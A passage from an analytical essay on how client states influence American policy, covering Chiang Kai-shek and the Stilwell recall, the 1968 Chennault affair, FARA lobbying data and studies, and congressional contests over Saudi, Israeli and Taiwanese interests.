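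After Pearl Harbor, the competition was between two generals. Joseph Stilwell, whom Marshall supported, became Chiang's chief of staff in early 1942. He wanted to train and equip Chinese divisions, reopen a land route through Burma and defeat the Japanese army in China. Claire Chennault, who had worked for Chiang before the war and now commanded American airmen in China, believed that a small air force could do most of the job. Chiang had good reason to prefer Chennault, because Stilwell's plan put an American in charge of the troops that kept Chiang in power, while Chennault's mainly required airfields and fuel.

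Roosevelt called Stilwell and Chennault to Washington in May 1943. Stilwell criticized Chiang harshly in front of Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill. Chennault answered with a warning from Soong that China might have to surrender if it did not get air support. Chennault's professional judgement as an American general gave credibility to the requests for aircraft that Soong had been making since 1940, while Soong's warning made Chennault's plan look urgent when he was losing an argument inside the army. Roosevelt, who also liked the plan because it was cheap, promised to raise deliveries by air over the Himalayas to 10,000 tons a month, when the route was carrying less than half that, and gave Chennault the first 4,700. Stilwell got approval for a campaign in northern Burma as compensation. Chiang agreed to it on condition that the Allies supplied, among other things,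 three battleships and eight aircraft carriers.

Soong now wanted Stilwell gone. On 29 September 1943 he reported to Chiang that Roosevelt had agreed to remove Stilwell and needed only a formal request. In mid-October Chiang changed his mind. Lin, who used Chiang's diaries, gives two main reasons. The Allies had just created a new command for South-East Asia under a British admiral, Lord Mountbatten, and an American general who wanted to fight in China would help keep Chinese troops from coming under British control. Chiang also feared Soong, whose American friends would probably fill the posts opened by Stilwell's departure. The brothers-in-law quarrelled bitterly, and Chiang kept Soong away from official events for three months. A client can be as divided as its patron, and Chiang gave up a concession he had almost won in Washington partly to weaken a rival at home.

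#### The recall

By the following summer Chiang needed Stilwell much less. Japan had launched Ichigo, its biggest offensive of the war in China, and was overrunning the airfields that Chennault's squadrons used. Stilwell and Marshall had warned that this would happen if the air force provoked Japan before a Chinese army could protect its bases. On 6 July 1944 Roosevelt proposed that Stilwell command all Chinese forces. Chiang accepted in principle, on conditions that included a personal emissary from the president and control over American supplies. In September Chiang threatened to withdraw his troops from Burma. Roosevelt replied with a message that Marshall's office had drafted, which demanded the command for Stilwell at once and threatened to end American aid.

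Chiang refused and asked for Stilwell's recall. He had some reason to think it would work. According to the U.S. Army's official history, by Charles Romanus and Riley Sunderland, H. H. Kung cabled him that Harry Hopkins had said over dinner that Roosevelt would give way if Chiang insisted. Hopkins maintained he had said nothing so definite. Roosevelt's emissary, Patrick Hurley, sided with Chiang and advised the president that he could not keep both men. In October Roosevelt brought Stilwell home.

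Lin thinks the recall suited Roosevelt as well. An election was three weeks away, his Republican opponent Thomas Dewey was doing well in the polls, and many people blamed Stilwell for the disaster in China. Recalling Stilwell let the president distance himself from it. This probably made the decision easier, but Chiang's strongest asset was his ability to refuse, since Roosevelt could hardly have forced a foreign head of state to hand over his army, regardless of the polls.

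No one involved gained much. Stilwell's successor, Albert Wedemeyer, did not demand command of all China's forces, so Chiang kept control of his army. But Chennault, whose plan had won in 1943, had lost many of his eastern bases and retired under pressure in the summer of 1945. The United States continued to fight Japan mainly through the Pacific, where Chinese politics did not interfere.

### Nixon, Anna Chennault and Saigon

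The best-known modern case centres on Chennault's widow, Anna. Born in Beijing, she was a prominent Republican fundraiser in Washington with friends in several Asian governments. In 1968 her friends included Bui Diem, South Vietnam's ambassador to the United States. South Vietnam, backed by half a million American troops, was fighting communist North Vietnam and the National Liberation Front, a northern-backed insurgency in the South.

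President Johnson was not running for re-election. In October his negotiators in Paris were close to a deal under which he would stop bombing North Vietnam and the North would accept the Saigon government at the peace talks. Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, feared progress because it would help Johnson's vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, who was catching up with Nixon.

The contacts had started in the summer. According to a campaign memorandum from early July, Chennault had apparently asked Bui Diem whether he would talk to Nixon. Nixon wrote on the memorandum that he would like to meet if it could be kept secret. On 12 July he met Chennault and Bui Diem in New York with his campaign manager, John Mitchell. Chennault later wrote that Nixon named her at that meeting as his channel to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu.

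#### What the notes and intercepts show

The clearest evidence about Nixon himself is the notes his aide H. R. Haldeman took of their telephone call on 22 October, which the biographer John A. Farrell brought to public attention around New Year 2017. Nixon's instructions included "Keep Anna Chennault working on SVN", meaning South Vietnam, and he asked whether there was any other way to "monkey wrench" Johnson's plan. He also wanted his secretary to contact Louis Kung, a son of H. H. Kung, and have him tell Saigon to hold firm.

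American intelligence was reading the embassy's cables. On 23 October Bui Diem reported to Thieu that many Republican friends had been in touch and "encouraged us to stand firm". Four days later he said he was in regular contact with Nixon's circle. Johnson announced the bombing halt on 31 October, with wider talks to follow the day after the election. On 2 November Thieu told his National Assembly that South Vietnam would not attend. The same day an FBI wiretap on the embassy recorded Chennault passing the ambassador a message from her "boss", who had called from New Mexico: "Hold on, we are gonna win." Nixon's running mate, Spiro Agnew, was in New Mexico that day, but the phone records the FBI checked did not establish that he had called her.

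Johnson was furious and called it treason in a phone call with the Senate Republican leader. Nixon phoned Johnson on 3 November to deny any part in it. Johnson's advisers recommended keeping quiet because they had no proof against Nixon personally, and going public would have meant admitting that the government spied on an ally's embassy. Humphrey did not use the story either. Nixon won by about half a million votes out of 73 million.

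Haldeman's notes make Nixon's denial very hard to believe, because they prove that he wanted the talks to fail and told people to work toward that. They do not record what Chennault then said to Saigon, and she writes in her memoir that she told Mitchell it would be unwise to try to influence the South Vietnamese.

#### Did Thieu need persuading?

The best evidence that the Republican messages influenced Thieu is the timing of his change of position. In mid-October he told the American ambassador in Saigon that he could accept a bombing halt. The messages arrived after that, and by the end of the month he was refusing to go to Paris.

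The details of the deal also gave Thieu reason to hold out. He learned that the National Liberation Front would sit at the table, and he had always refused to treat it as a separate party. If he had accepted that, he might not have lasted long as president. He could also read in American newspapers that Humphrey had promised on 30 September to stop the bombing, and a CIA report from late October described him telling visitors that Johnson was pushing the talks to get Humphrey elected. He thus had strong reasons to wait for Nixon before anyone asked him to. Bui Diem wrote in his memoirs that he had made no secret deal with the Republicans, and Luke Nichter doubts in *The Year That Broke Politics* (2023) that Chennault made much difference.

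Her messages may still have influenced Thieu by making refusal seem safer. Defying Johnson was dangerous because Thieu's government depended on American money and troops. The risk was much smaller if Thieu believed that the next president would not punish him and might be grateful, and Bui Diem's cables gave him grounds to believe it. Nixon's campaign would then be a contributing cause even if Thieu already wanted to refuse, though nobody can say how important it was. Nixon also probably did not prevent a peace, since Saigon agreed to join the talks within a month of the election and they then dragged on for four years.

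Both American parties were trying to use Thieu that autumn. Johnson had serious reasons for wanting peace talks, but Thieu's presence in Paris would also have helped Humphrey, while his absence helped Nixon. After Nixon won, his interest changed. Chennault wrote that Mitchell soon asked her to persuade Saigon to go to Paris after all, and that when she protested, he told her this was politics.

### Who was using whom

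Knowing who made the first approach is of limited help in deciding whether the faction or the client was using the other, because the person who made it often had ties to both sides. Claire Chennault had been on Chiang's payroll before he became an American general. John Macpherson worked for the Nawab before he worked for the Company. Anna Chennault was an American citizen and a Republican, so the approach of July 1968 looks like a faction recruiting a client. But she also had her own anticommunist convictions and friends in Saigon, and might have made the introduction whoever the candidate was.

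Payments are easier to trace, but they don't always show who was using whom. The Nawab paid his creditors enormous sums, which suggests that he was buying a faction's support. But the money came from taxes on peasants, which the Company also claimed, and the creditors kept supplying new debt, so they were also exploiting him. In wartime China, American taxpayers paid for everyone involved. No one has shown that money passed between Nixon's campaign and Saigon in either direction. Some arrangements are exchanges in which neither side exploits the other, such as the American generals' support for Spain in return for its bases.

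How much each side gained depends on when one counts. In 1785 the Nawab seemed to have won, since the inquiry had been stopped and Tanjore owed him tribute. By 1801 his family had lost its territory, while the creditors were still collecting. In 1968 Thieu got a delay of a few weeks and a president he preferred. Nixon won the presidency, and in 1973 he pressed Thieu into accepting a peace agreement that left North Vietnamese troops in the South. Chiang did better than either ruler because he could withdraw from the Americans' quarrel when it suited him, as he did in October 1943.

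The freedom to leave is probably the most useful sign of which side is using the other. When Nixon's interests and Thieu's diverged after the election, Nixon's people changed their request and Thieu had to adjust. The Nawab depended on his creditors after about 1770, because he had no other way to pay the Company. They also needed him until 1784, when the government took responsibility for getting them paid. Several American factions courted Chiang, and none of them could command his army without his consent.

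The records also bias the answer, because historians can show what a client intended only when its papers survive and someone has read them. Lin can explain Chiang's reversal of 1943 because Chiang kept a diary. No comparable source has settled what Thieu was thinking in the last week of October 1968. The Nawab's descendants kept a large collection of Persian papers, now in Chennai (formerly Madras), but J. D. Gurney, whose 1968 study of the debts is the fullest, said he had only skimmed it. Most of what is known about the Nawab's motives still comes from people who lent him money, people who wanted to expose the lenders, or people who worked for the Company that took his country.

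## What the lobbying data show

Historians have had to guess at much of what the Nawab and Thieu intended. Recent lobbying in the United States is more systematically documented, because many people who lobby there for foreign governments must report whom they met and when. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) allows lobbying but requires registrants to describe their activities to the Justice Department every six months. It covers political work, publicity and fundraising for a foreign principal, which can be a government, party, company or private person.

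The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* (2026) counts registrations for principals in 219 countries and territories between 2001 and 2021, led by Saudi Arabia and Japan with 148 each and Ukraine with 145. Much of the registered work is not lobbying. Public relations accounts for about 60% of the entries, lobbying for 28% and tourism promotion for nearly as many, with some entries counted under more than one heading. Spending totals mislead for the same reason. According to the Quincy Institute's *New Research* (2024), China had spent $418 million on registered agents since 2016, more than any other country, but most of it went to two Chinese state media outlets with negligible American audiences.

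### What the filings leave out

FARA applies only to people who act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction. Greek Americans who press Congress for aid to Greece on their own initiative do not have to register, and AIPAC, which lobbies as an American organization, does not register under FARA either. Pevehouse and Vabulas's *Who Lobbies* also excludes ethnic lobbies made up of Americans from its definition of foreign lobbying. Statistics based on FARA filings therefore cannot test Mearsheimer and Walt's argument.

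Diplomats remain exempt from disclosure, as they were in the days of the China Lobby. An ambassador's dinner with a senator does not appear in the records, nor would a prime minister's visit to the Situation Room. A country with a well-connected embassy can therefore have excellent access but almost no recorded lobbying.

Most lobbyists for foreign companies have also dropped out of the FARA data. Since 1995 they have been able to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which requires them to name the chamber or agency they contacted but not the person. FARA.us' *Origins and Purpose* describes a sharp fall in registrations around that time. By 2014 active registrations were 60% below their late-1980s peak, according to the Justice Department speech *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. Much of that fall was a change in where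 lobbyists registered, so it is weak evidence about the amount of foreign lobbying.

Some lobbyists do not register, and for decades they ran little risk of prosecution. Hickey counts seven criminal prosecutions under the act between 1966 and 2016. In May 2026 a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida. Prosecutors said he had taken millions of dollars to lobby secretly for Venezuelan interests tied to Nicolás Maduro's government. Gaps like this in the data may never be filled. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the duty to register ends when the work does, so the government can no longer sue a former agent in that court's jurisdiction to make him file late.

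### 230,000 meetings

Grotteria and colleagues built the largest collection of these records. They used more than 12,000 filings to identify over 230,000 face-to-face meetings between 2000 and 2018. About 180,000 were with members of Congress, 45,000 with federal agency officials and 1,500 with state governors. The median country's lobbyists met 11 members of Congress a year, while those of a country at the ninetieth percentile met almost 90.

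The lobbyists met conservatives and liberals about equally often. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that donations are associated with access only among the like-minded, but a client can hire lobbyists from both parties. Turkey hired former House leaders from both, and its meetings covered the whole political spectrum. Legislators who left the committees that control spending met lobbyists about as often in the two years after leaving as in the two years before, which suggests that the lobbyists were not only after the next vote.

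Grotteria and colleagues found that these meetings had no clear effect on legislators' donations from individuals or their chances of re-election, as one would expect if most voters do not care about the meetings. Legislators who met a country's lobbyists were also 3.5 times as likely to get a privately sponsored trip there.

None of this shows that the meetings changed a decision, because countries tend to lobby when relations are already improving. In a June 2023 draft, Grotteria and colleagues found that a country was more likely to lobby Congress after a year in which it had sold more to the United States or received more presidential visits. Better relations could therefore lead to both more lobbying and more aid.

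### What happens when a legislator dies

To get around this problem, Grotteria and colleagues studied how state and local subsidies to companies changed after members of Congress died in office. Governments give these subsidies to get companies to build or expand in a particular place. Suppose a congressman had met Japanese lobbyists but not Swiss ones, and companies from both countries were getting subsidies in his district. After his death, a local recession or a new governor would affect both sets of companies. If the Japanese companies' subsidies then fell relative to the Swiss companies', the lost contact would be the most likely reason. Deaths suit this comparison better than election defeats because the local troubles that lead voters to remove a congressman could also change the subsidies.

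After a country's contact died, its companies became 5 percentage points less likely to receive a subsidy, compared with other foreign companies. The subsidy amount fell by 70%. The gap closed after about three years, which may be how long lobbyists need to get to know a successor.

The 70% fall is probably less dramatic than it sounds. Grotteria and colleagues measure amounts as the logarithm of the subsidy plus one, which lets them include the many cases where a company got nothing. On this scale, a $1.2 million subsidy counts as about 14 and no subsidy counts as zero. If 5 in every 100 cases go from $1.2 million to nothing and the rest stay the same, the average falls by 0.7. Their June 2023 draft reported a fall of 0.309 on such a scale as "31 percent", and a fall of 0.7 would become 70% in the same way. The second result may therefore be mostly the first one in another form.

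To see the difference in money, suppose one country's companies have a 20% chance each year of winning a $1.2 million subsidy in a certain district, worth $240,000 a year on average. If the chance drops to 15%, the average falls by a quarter, to $180,000. If the chance actually fell by 70%, the average would be only $72,000.

The comparison also measures the effect of having the contact, which is not quite the same as the effect of lobbying. A congressman who wanted Japanese car plants in his district would probably have met Japan's lobbyists and helped Japanese companies without any persuasion. Those companies would lose his help when he died, even if lobbying had not won it. And the direct beneficiaries are companies, while a client government usually wants aid, arms or protection for itself.

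Governors and their staff usually have more say over these subsidies than members of Congress do, although both of Mississippi's senators often met the lobbyists when the state gave the Japanese tyre maker Yokohama $325 million. Across the whole sample, the link between meetings and subsidies was far stronger for governors than for members of the House, and there was no link for senators. These comparisons are only correlations, so they do not show that the meetings led to the subsidies.

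### How the results changed between drafts

Grotteria and colleagues have revised their main results considerably.

| Draft | Aid after a legislator's death | Subsidies after a legislator's death |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.7 million lost per meeting | Companies lost $250,000 in subsidies and contracts |
| June 2023 | 31% less aid, or $4.4 million per meeting | Not a main result |
| September 2023 | Not a main result; aid rests on correlation | Chance down 5 points, amount down 70% |

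The per-meeting figures most obviously appeal to journalists, but they are the weakest. Grotteria and colleagues got $4.4 million by taking 31% of the average aid in that sample ($795 million), a loss of $247 million, and dividing it by the number of meetings, evidently about 56. But a few very large recipients pull the average up. In the September draft, the median country received about $16 million a year, and 31% of that is $5 million, or less than $100,000 per meeting.

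The September draft also explains that it relies on subsidies because so many committees and agencies are involved in aid that it is hard to connect one legislator to one country's share. That difficulty is a good reason to distrust the earlier estimates, and it leaves the claim about aid with much weaker support.

The correlation between meetings and aid also changed a great deal. In the June draft, doubling a country's meetings with members of the relevant committees was associated with nearly eight times as much aid from an agency. In September, doubling its meetings with legislators was associated with about 7% more aid. The two calculations differ in design, but a change this large shows that the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' choices.

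### A worked example for aid

Grotteria and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of American aid with respect to lobbyists' meetings with members of Congress is 0.095, after allowing for the recipient country's economy, trade and politics. They add one to the number of meetings before taking logarithms, so going from 19 meetings one year to 39 the next counts as an exact doubling. For a country that received $174 million in aid, the average in the September draft, the predicted amount is multiplied by 2 to the power 0.095, or 1.068. That is an extra $12 million, or about $600,000 for each of the 20 new meetings.

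The estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.056, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $2 million to a gain of about $27 million. For a country at the median, the predicted gain is only about $1 million. Even if the correlation is real, it does not show that the meetings caused the aid.

The link is stronger for the agencies that distribute the money. Doubling a country's meetings with an agency's officials was associated with about 18% more aid from that agency. This might mean that officials have more discretion than legislators, as Keohane and Nye's account of transgovernmental dealings suggests. It might also mean that countries meet with the agencies that already run programmes in them.

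The trade data also leave it unclear whether lobbying changes what legislators do. A single meeting with a country's lobbyists in a given month was associated with a rise from 0.04% to 0.09% in the chance that the legislator sponsored a tariff bill favourable to that country. The chance more than doubled but stayed below one in a thousand, and lobbyists have good reason to meet legislators who are already drafting such bills.

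Some successful lobbying would not show up in these correlations. Guatemala's lobbyists worked in 2003 to stop Congress from cutting its aid, as Ethiopia's did in 2007. When such an effort succeeds, meetings increase and aid stays the same, so the lobbying appears to have had no effect. Clients find it easier to block a change than to win something new, so the correlations could miss a good deal of influence. They could just as easily overstate it, and the aid data cannot show which error is larger.

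### Human rights reports

The other main study, *Nudging the Needle* (Pevehouse and Vabulas 2019), compared the State Department's yearly reports on human rights in other countries with FARA filings from 1976 to 2012. Other things being equal, countries that lobbied more got more favourable reports. These reports matter because a bad one can affect a country's aid and trade or lead to sanctions.

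A country's State Department report might improve because its government had stopped torturing people, so Vabulas and Pevehouse compared each report with the department's previous ones and with Amnesty International's. Suppose the State Department and Amnesty both rate a country 4 on a scale where 5 is the worst. The country hires lobbyists, and the next year the State Department rates it 3 while Amnesty still rates it 4. Conditions in the country probably have not changed much, so something else led the State Department to give it a better rating.

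Lobbyists may have given officials favourable information, which is how Vabulas and Pevehouse expect countries to lobby. The main alternative explanation is that Washington goes easier on governments it needs. If a country becomes more useful, for example by offering a base, the State Department might soften its report in the same years that the country hires more lobbyists, while Amnesty would have no reason to soften its own. The comparison with Amnesty therefore controls well for real changes in human rights but less well for changes in American interests, the explanation that Feaver's kind of evidence would favour.

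Even so, human rights reports are a plausible place to find influence because, like a factory subsidy in Mississippi, they rarely get a president's attention.

### Why the data say little about war

Neither study covers the decisions that matter most to many clients, which are whether the patron will fight for them, sign a treaty or restrain an enemy. The test based on legislators' deaths works because there are thousands of subsidies, each in a place that a particular member represents. Wars and alliances are few, and a president usually has far more influence over them than any single legislator. Spain's supporters failed to get it a defence treaty in 1970, but one case cannot show how much lobbying usually contributes to such treaties.

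The gap matters for the argument between the four views, because a client could win millions in aid and a more favorable human rights report while its patron's own interests decided every question of war and peace. A client could also have most of its influence over war, through supporters who never register, and that influence would not appear in the filings. The 70% figure is a result about local business subsidies, not evidence about the war on Iran.

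### Disclosure since February 2025

The data have probably become less reliable since the last year that Grotteria and colleagues studied. On 5 February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the unit that administers the act to focus on civil enforcement and public guidance. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), she also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence. Weissman (2026) pointed out to a House committee that Bondi had herself registered in 2019 to lobby for Qatar.

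In August 2025, prosecutors cited the memo when they asked a court to dismiss foreign-agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, according to Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review. They had also accused him of taking bribes from Azerbaijan's government. President Trump pardoned him on the remaining charges in December. The Justice Department brought no significant new FARA prosecutions that year.

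The government is still trying to enforce the act, however. In September 2025 Trump ordered counterterrorism investigators to look for FARA violations by organizations with foreign ties that support political violence. *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, by the lawyers Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, treats Rivera's conviction as one sign of an increasingly aggressive approach. But prosecutors charged him years before Trump's order, and law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to stress the risk. Inside Political Law's *Foreign Agents Registration Act* also describes an unusual press release in which the Justice Department warned unregistered agents that they could be liable.

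New rules may shrink the record further. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department said it planned to finish revising its FARA regulations and expected to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use. Six US states passed their own versions of FARA in 2025, but these mostly cover countries such as China, Russia and Iran, so they will add little about America's client states.

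Early figures on filings are mixed. Saul Ewing found slightly more registrations in 2025 than in 2024, with Israel, Pakistan and Taiwan among the countries newly prominent on the list. But *Foreign agent disclosures already down more than 30%* (2025), a column in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports that lobbyists filed over 30% fewer talking points and other informational materials in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Both could be true if agents still register but disclose less of what they do. The column attributes the drop to the memo, but that can only be part of the explanation, because it also reports a fall of over 40% since 2022, which implies that filings had already dropped by about a seventh before Bondi took office.

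Reported spending had been rising steeply until then. The ten most active countries disclosed $205 million in 2016 and $742 million in 2023, according to the same column, though Quincy's own figures for China show that such totals include a lot of spending on broadcasting. Only partial figures exist for 2025 and 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections* (2026) found that lobbyists for foreign clients had given well over $7 million to state and federal campaigns since January 2025. ACDC's *The Leniency Lobby*, a report on lobbying against American corruption cases, describes a former prime minister of Mongolia and his son, whom the Justice Department accused of buying two New York flats with corrupt money. They paid lobbyists at least $4.8 million, about a third of what the flats were worth.

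These sums include only what lobbyists chose to declare, so the true totals may be higher. Weaker disclosure would also distort any repeat of the studies with newer data. If the clients with the most to hide stop reporting their meetings but keep getting aid, they will appear to get it without lobbying, and the link between meetings and aid will look weaker than it is.

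## When a client and the patron's leader want opposite things

Lobbying records provide little evidence of influence over treaties and large arms sales. Public contests in Congress are better evidence because both sides announce what they want, and the vote or the president's next decision shows who gave way. In six well-documented contests, members of Congress who supported Israel, Taiwan or Ukraine opposed a president.

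### Radar planes for Saudi Arabia, 1981

In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia $8.5 billion worth of arms. The main items were five AWACS (airborne warning and control system) aircraft, which carry a large radar for tracking other planes. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate agrees to sell U.S. radar planes to Saudis* described it as the largest single arms sale the United States had ever proposed. Israel, another U.S. client, opposed the sale, but Reagan agreed with the Saudis.

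The dispute had started three years earlier. In 1978 the Senate approved the sale of F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia by 54 votes to 44. To get those votes, President Carter made concessions to Israel's friends. He promised more F-15s to Israel and promised not to sell the Saudis anything that would increase their planes' range or ability to attack ground targets. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AWACS Sale*, Carter decided in principle to break the promise about Saudi sales after losing the 1980 election. Voteview's *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 338* lists extra fuel tanks for the F-15s in the 1981 package.

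Israel's supporters lobbied Congress directly. The Saudis had no large diaspora to call on, and Fascinating Politics' *The AWACS Controversy* (2025) describes them lobbying American businesses, which then supported the sale. On 14 October the House voted 301 to 111 to reject it, with Republicans opposing Reagan 108 to 78. But under the law at the time, Congress could stop the sale only if both chambers disapproved, so Reagan needed to win only the Senate. *House Votes 301-111 to Reject Arms Package to Saudi Arabia*, from the Jewish news agency JTA, reported that a majority there was still thought to be against him.

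Reagan met and telephoned senators one by one. He argued that a defeat would make the United States look unreliable, and he could also point out that the country had just lost a friend in the region, Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, whom assassins had killed on 6 October. He also said publicly that it was not the business of other nations to make American foreign policy. On 28 October the resolution to block the sale failed by 48 votes to 52. JTA's *Late News Bulletin* named four long-time opponents of the sale who had switched that day. If three of them had not switched, the Senate would have blocked the sale by 51 to 49.

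In *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Reporters* (1981), Reagan said he had offered no deals. But in a letter to the Senate the same day, he promised to certify several conditions before delivering the aircraft, including progress toward peace in the region with substantial Saudi help. Israel's friends lost the vote but won some safeguards, and a president otherwise sympathetic to Israel publicly rebuked it.

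### Loan guarantees for Israel, 1991–92

On 21 January 1991, six days into the Gulf War, Israel's finance minister told a visiting American official that Israel would need $13 billion. According to MERIP's *Bush Locks Horns with Shamir* (1991), $3 billion was compensation for Iraqi missile attacks and $10 billion was loan guarantees to help Israel house immigrants from the Soviet Union. A loan guarantee is a promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not. Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* explains that such guarantees let Israel borrow at lower interest and for up to 30 years instead of five to seven. They were worth much less than $10 billion to Israel. If they cut the interest rate by two percentage points, for example, Israel would save $200 million a year on the full sum.

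In 1991 President George H. W. Bush was trying to convene a peace conference between Israel and the Arab states. He feared that the loan guarantees Israel wanted from the United States would help its prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, expand settlements in the occupied West Bank, and that a fight over the guarantees would keep Arab governments away. In March, at his administration's request, the main American Jewish organizations agreed to wait until September before pressing for the guarantees. Bush then asked Congress to wait another 120 days.

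On 12 September about 1,000 pro-Israel activists came to Capitol Hill to lobby for the guarantees, and Bush hastily called a press conference. He threatened a veto and said he was "one lonely little guy" facing something like a thousand lobbyists (Bush 1991, *The President's News Conference*). His position was stronger than the joke suggested. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so he needed the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. He also refused to promise to support the guarantees after the 120 days.

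Congress never voted on whether to defy Bush. By the end of September, the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Prevailing in Battle With Israeli Lobby* called the effect of his initial victory on opinion at home "stunning" and contrary to some of the conventional wisdom. The country was in recession, and the first question at Bush's press conference was about people who would rather see foreign aid spent on jobless Americans. Bush had got ordinary voters to think about an issue they usually left to a committed minority.

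In March 1992 Bush rejected a compromise from two senior senators, and one of them cancelled the hearing on the guarantees. That June, Israeli voters replaced Shamir's government with one led by Yitzhak Rabin, who had promised to curb settlement building. In August Bush announced that he would "recommend enthusiastically" guarantees for up to $10 billion, and Congress authorized them. Israel got the whole sum about a year late, and Shamir lost more from the dispute than Israel did. Bush's refusal may have contributed to Shamir's defeat, though Israelis had many other reasons to vote against him.

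Shoshana Cardin, who chaired the main umbrella group of American Jewish organizations, conceded in JTA's *Defeat in Battle for Loan Guarantees Seen As Beyond Jewish Groups' Control* (1992) that agreeing to wait in March 1991 "may have been an error". Israel had just endured Iraqi missiles without retaliating then, and few people realized how deep the American recession would be.

The dispute also hurt Bush. His remark about lobbyists, for which he later apologized, set off a wave of antisemitic letters. The remark probably had little effect on the election. JTA's *Bush Agreement on Loan Guarantees Seen As Reducing Strains with Israel* gives his share of the Jewish vote in 1988 as 30%. Jews were about 4% of American voters, so if every one of those supporters had switched to Bill Clinton in 1992, they would have accounted for 2.4 percentage points of his winning margin of more than five.

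### The Iran nuclear agreement, 2015

President Obama wanted an agreement that would limit Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Netanyahu thought it would leave Iran able to build a bomb. In January 2015, without consulting the White House, the Republican speaker of the House, John Boehner, invited Netanyahu to address Congress. On 3 March Netanyahu told a joint meeting of Congress that the deal would be bad. More than 50 Democrats stayed away.

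In May a new law gave Congress 60 days to review any agreement, and in July the negotiators reached one. To stop it, opponents needed 60 Senate votes to end debate, then had to pass a resolution of disapproval in both chambers and override Obama's veto with 67 senators and two-thirds of the House. The Republicans had 54 senators, so they needed 13 from the Democratic side for the override.

Hundreds of AIPAC activists lobbied Congress the day before the Senate voted on whether to end debate on a resolution rejecting the Iran nuclear deal. The vote, on 10 September, was 58 to 42, two short of the number required. Four Democrats voted to end debate: Bob Menendez, Ben Cardin, Chuck Schumer and Joe Manchin, who had all announced their opposition to the deal beforehand (Siegel, 2015, *Senate Democrats Block Vote to Reject Iran Nuclear Deal, Handing Obama Victory*). The last attempt, a week later,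 failed by 56 to 42. The House voted on three other measures about Iran but never on the resolution itself (Lincoln Daily News, 2015).

Netanyahu's speech may well have made his task harder. He needed Democratic votes, but he had accepted a Republican invitation to oppose a Democratic president in public, weeks before an Israeli election in which he was a candidate. In 1981, by contrast, Republicans could vote against Reagan without seeming to change sides. Boehner gained from the speech whether or not the agreement survived, as one would expect if a faction was using the client. Many Democrats supported the agreement on its merits, however, and no one can say how many of the nine missing votes were lost because of the speech.

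Obama's victory also depended on his decision not to submit the agreement as a treaty. Treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and he had 42 supporters. This also meant that his successor could abandon the agreement without asking Congress. Trump did so in 2018, and Netanyahu got what he wanted less than three years after losing the vote.

### The Taiwan Relations Act, 1979

Congress had more success when it opposed Carter over Taiwan. In December 1978 he announced that the United States would recognize the government in Beijing from 1 January, withdraw recognition from Taiwan, and end its defence treaty with the island after a year's notice. His officials had barely consulted Congress during the negotiations. Taiwan's supporters could not reverse the decision. They had failed even to keep Taiwan's seat at the United Nations in 1971, when the Committee of One Million lost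 its last campaign.

But Carter needed a new law to keep up trade and other unofficial ties with a government he no longer recognized, which gave Taiwan's supporters a chance to shape the policy. The bill he sent to Congress contained no commitment on Taiwan's security, so they rewrote it to declare that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force would be "of grave concern to the United States" and to provide for continued sales of defensive arms. Both chambers passed it by well over the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Carter signed it in April 1979.

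Taiwan's government lobbied for such changes, but many members of Congress also resented Carter's secrecy and might have strengthened the bill anyway. Coyer argues that Congress set the political limits within which presidents made China policy, and quotes Michael Oksenberg, Carter's China specialist on the National Security Council staff. Oksenberg later wrote that whenever Congress immersed itself in China policy, its impact had been "profound and lasting".

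The Taiwan Relations Act, which Taiwan's supporters won in 1979, still commits the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself, "as determined by the president and the Congress". It does not force a president to sell anything, so presidents control the timing. In January 2026 Congress informally cleared a package worth about $14 billion. As of 9 November, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026), the Trump administration had still not formally notified Congress of the sale. White House officials cited American needs in the war with Iran, while Trump called the sales a "very good negotiating chip" with China. This was the fourth long interruption in 21 years.

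### A visa for Lee Teng-hui, 1995

Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, had a doctorate from Cornell University and wanted to attend a reunion there. The United States had not let a Taiwanese president visit since 1979. In 1994 it refused Lee a visa for that year's reunion and would not let him spend the night in Honolulu on his way to Central America, a slight that The Independent said had prompted protests in Congress. Clinton's officials assured Beijing that Lee would not get a visa in 1995 either.

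Taiwan worked through Congress. In 1994 a research institute close to Taiwan's ruling party hired Cassidy & Associates, a Washington lobbying firm. In May 1995 the House voted 396 to 0 and the Senate 97 to 1 for a nonbinding resolution urging Clinton to admit Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. Clinton granted the visa on 22 May, and Lee spoke at Cornell in June.

The lobbyists probably made it easier for members to act, but they can hardly have produced near-unanimity on their own. Members were supporting a democratizing country against a dictatorship, at no expense to the budget. According to the Congressional Record (1995), Senator Frank Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, framed the issue as whether Beijing should dictate who could visit the United States, and few senators would want to vote that it should. American policy was already moving in Taiwan's favor. *1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation*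 (Ross 2000) traces a three-year change that included the sale of 150 F-16 fighters in 1992. The diaspora was not simply working for Lee, either. *Lee Teng-hui now welcome to the USA* (1995), published in Taiwan Communiqué, a newsletter by Taiwanese abroad, welcomed the decision but added that Lee needed to improve democracy at home.

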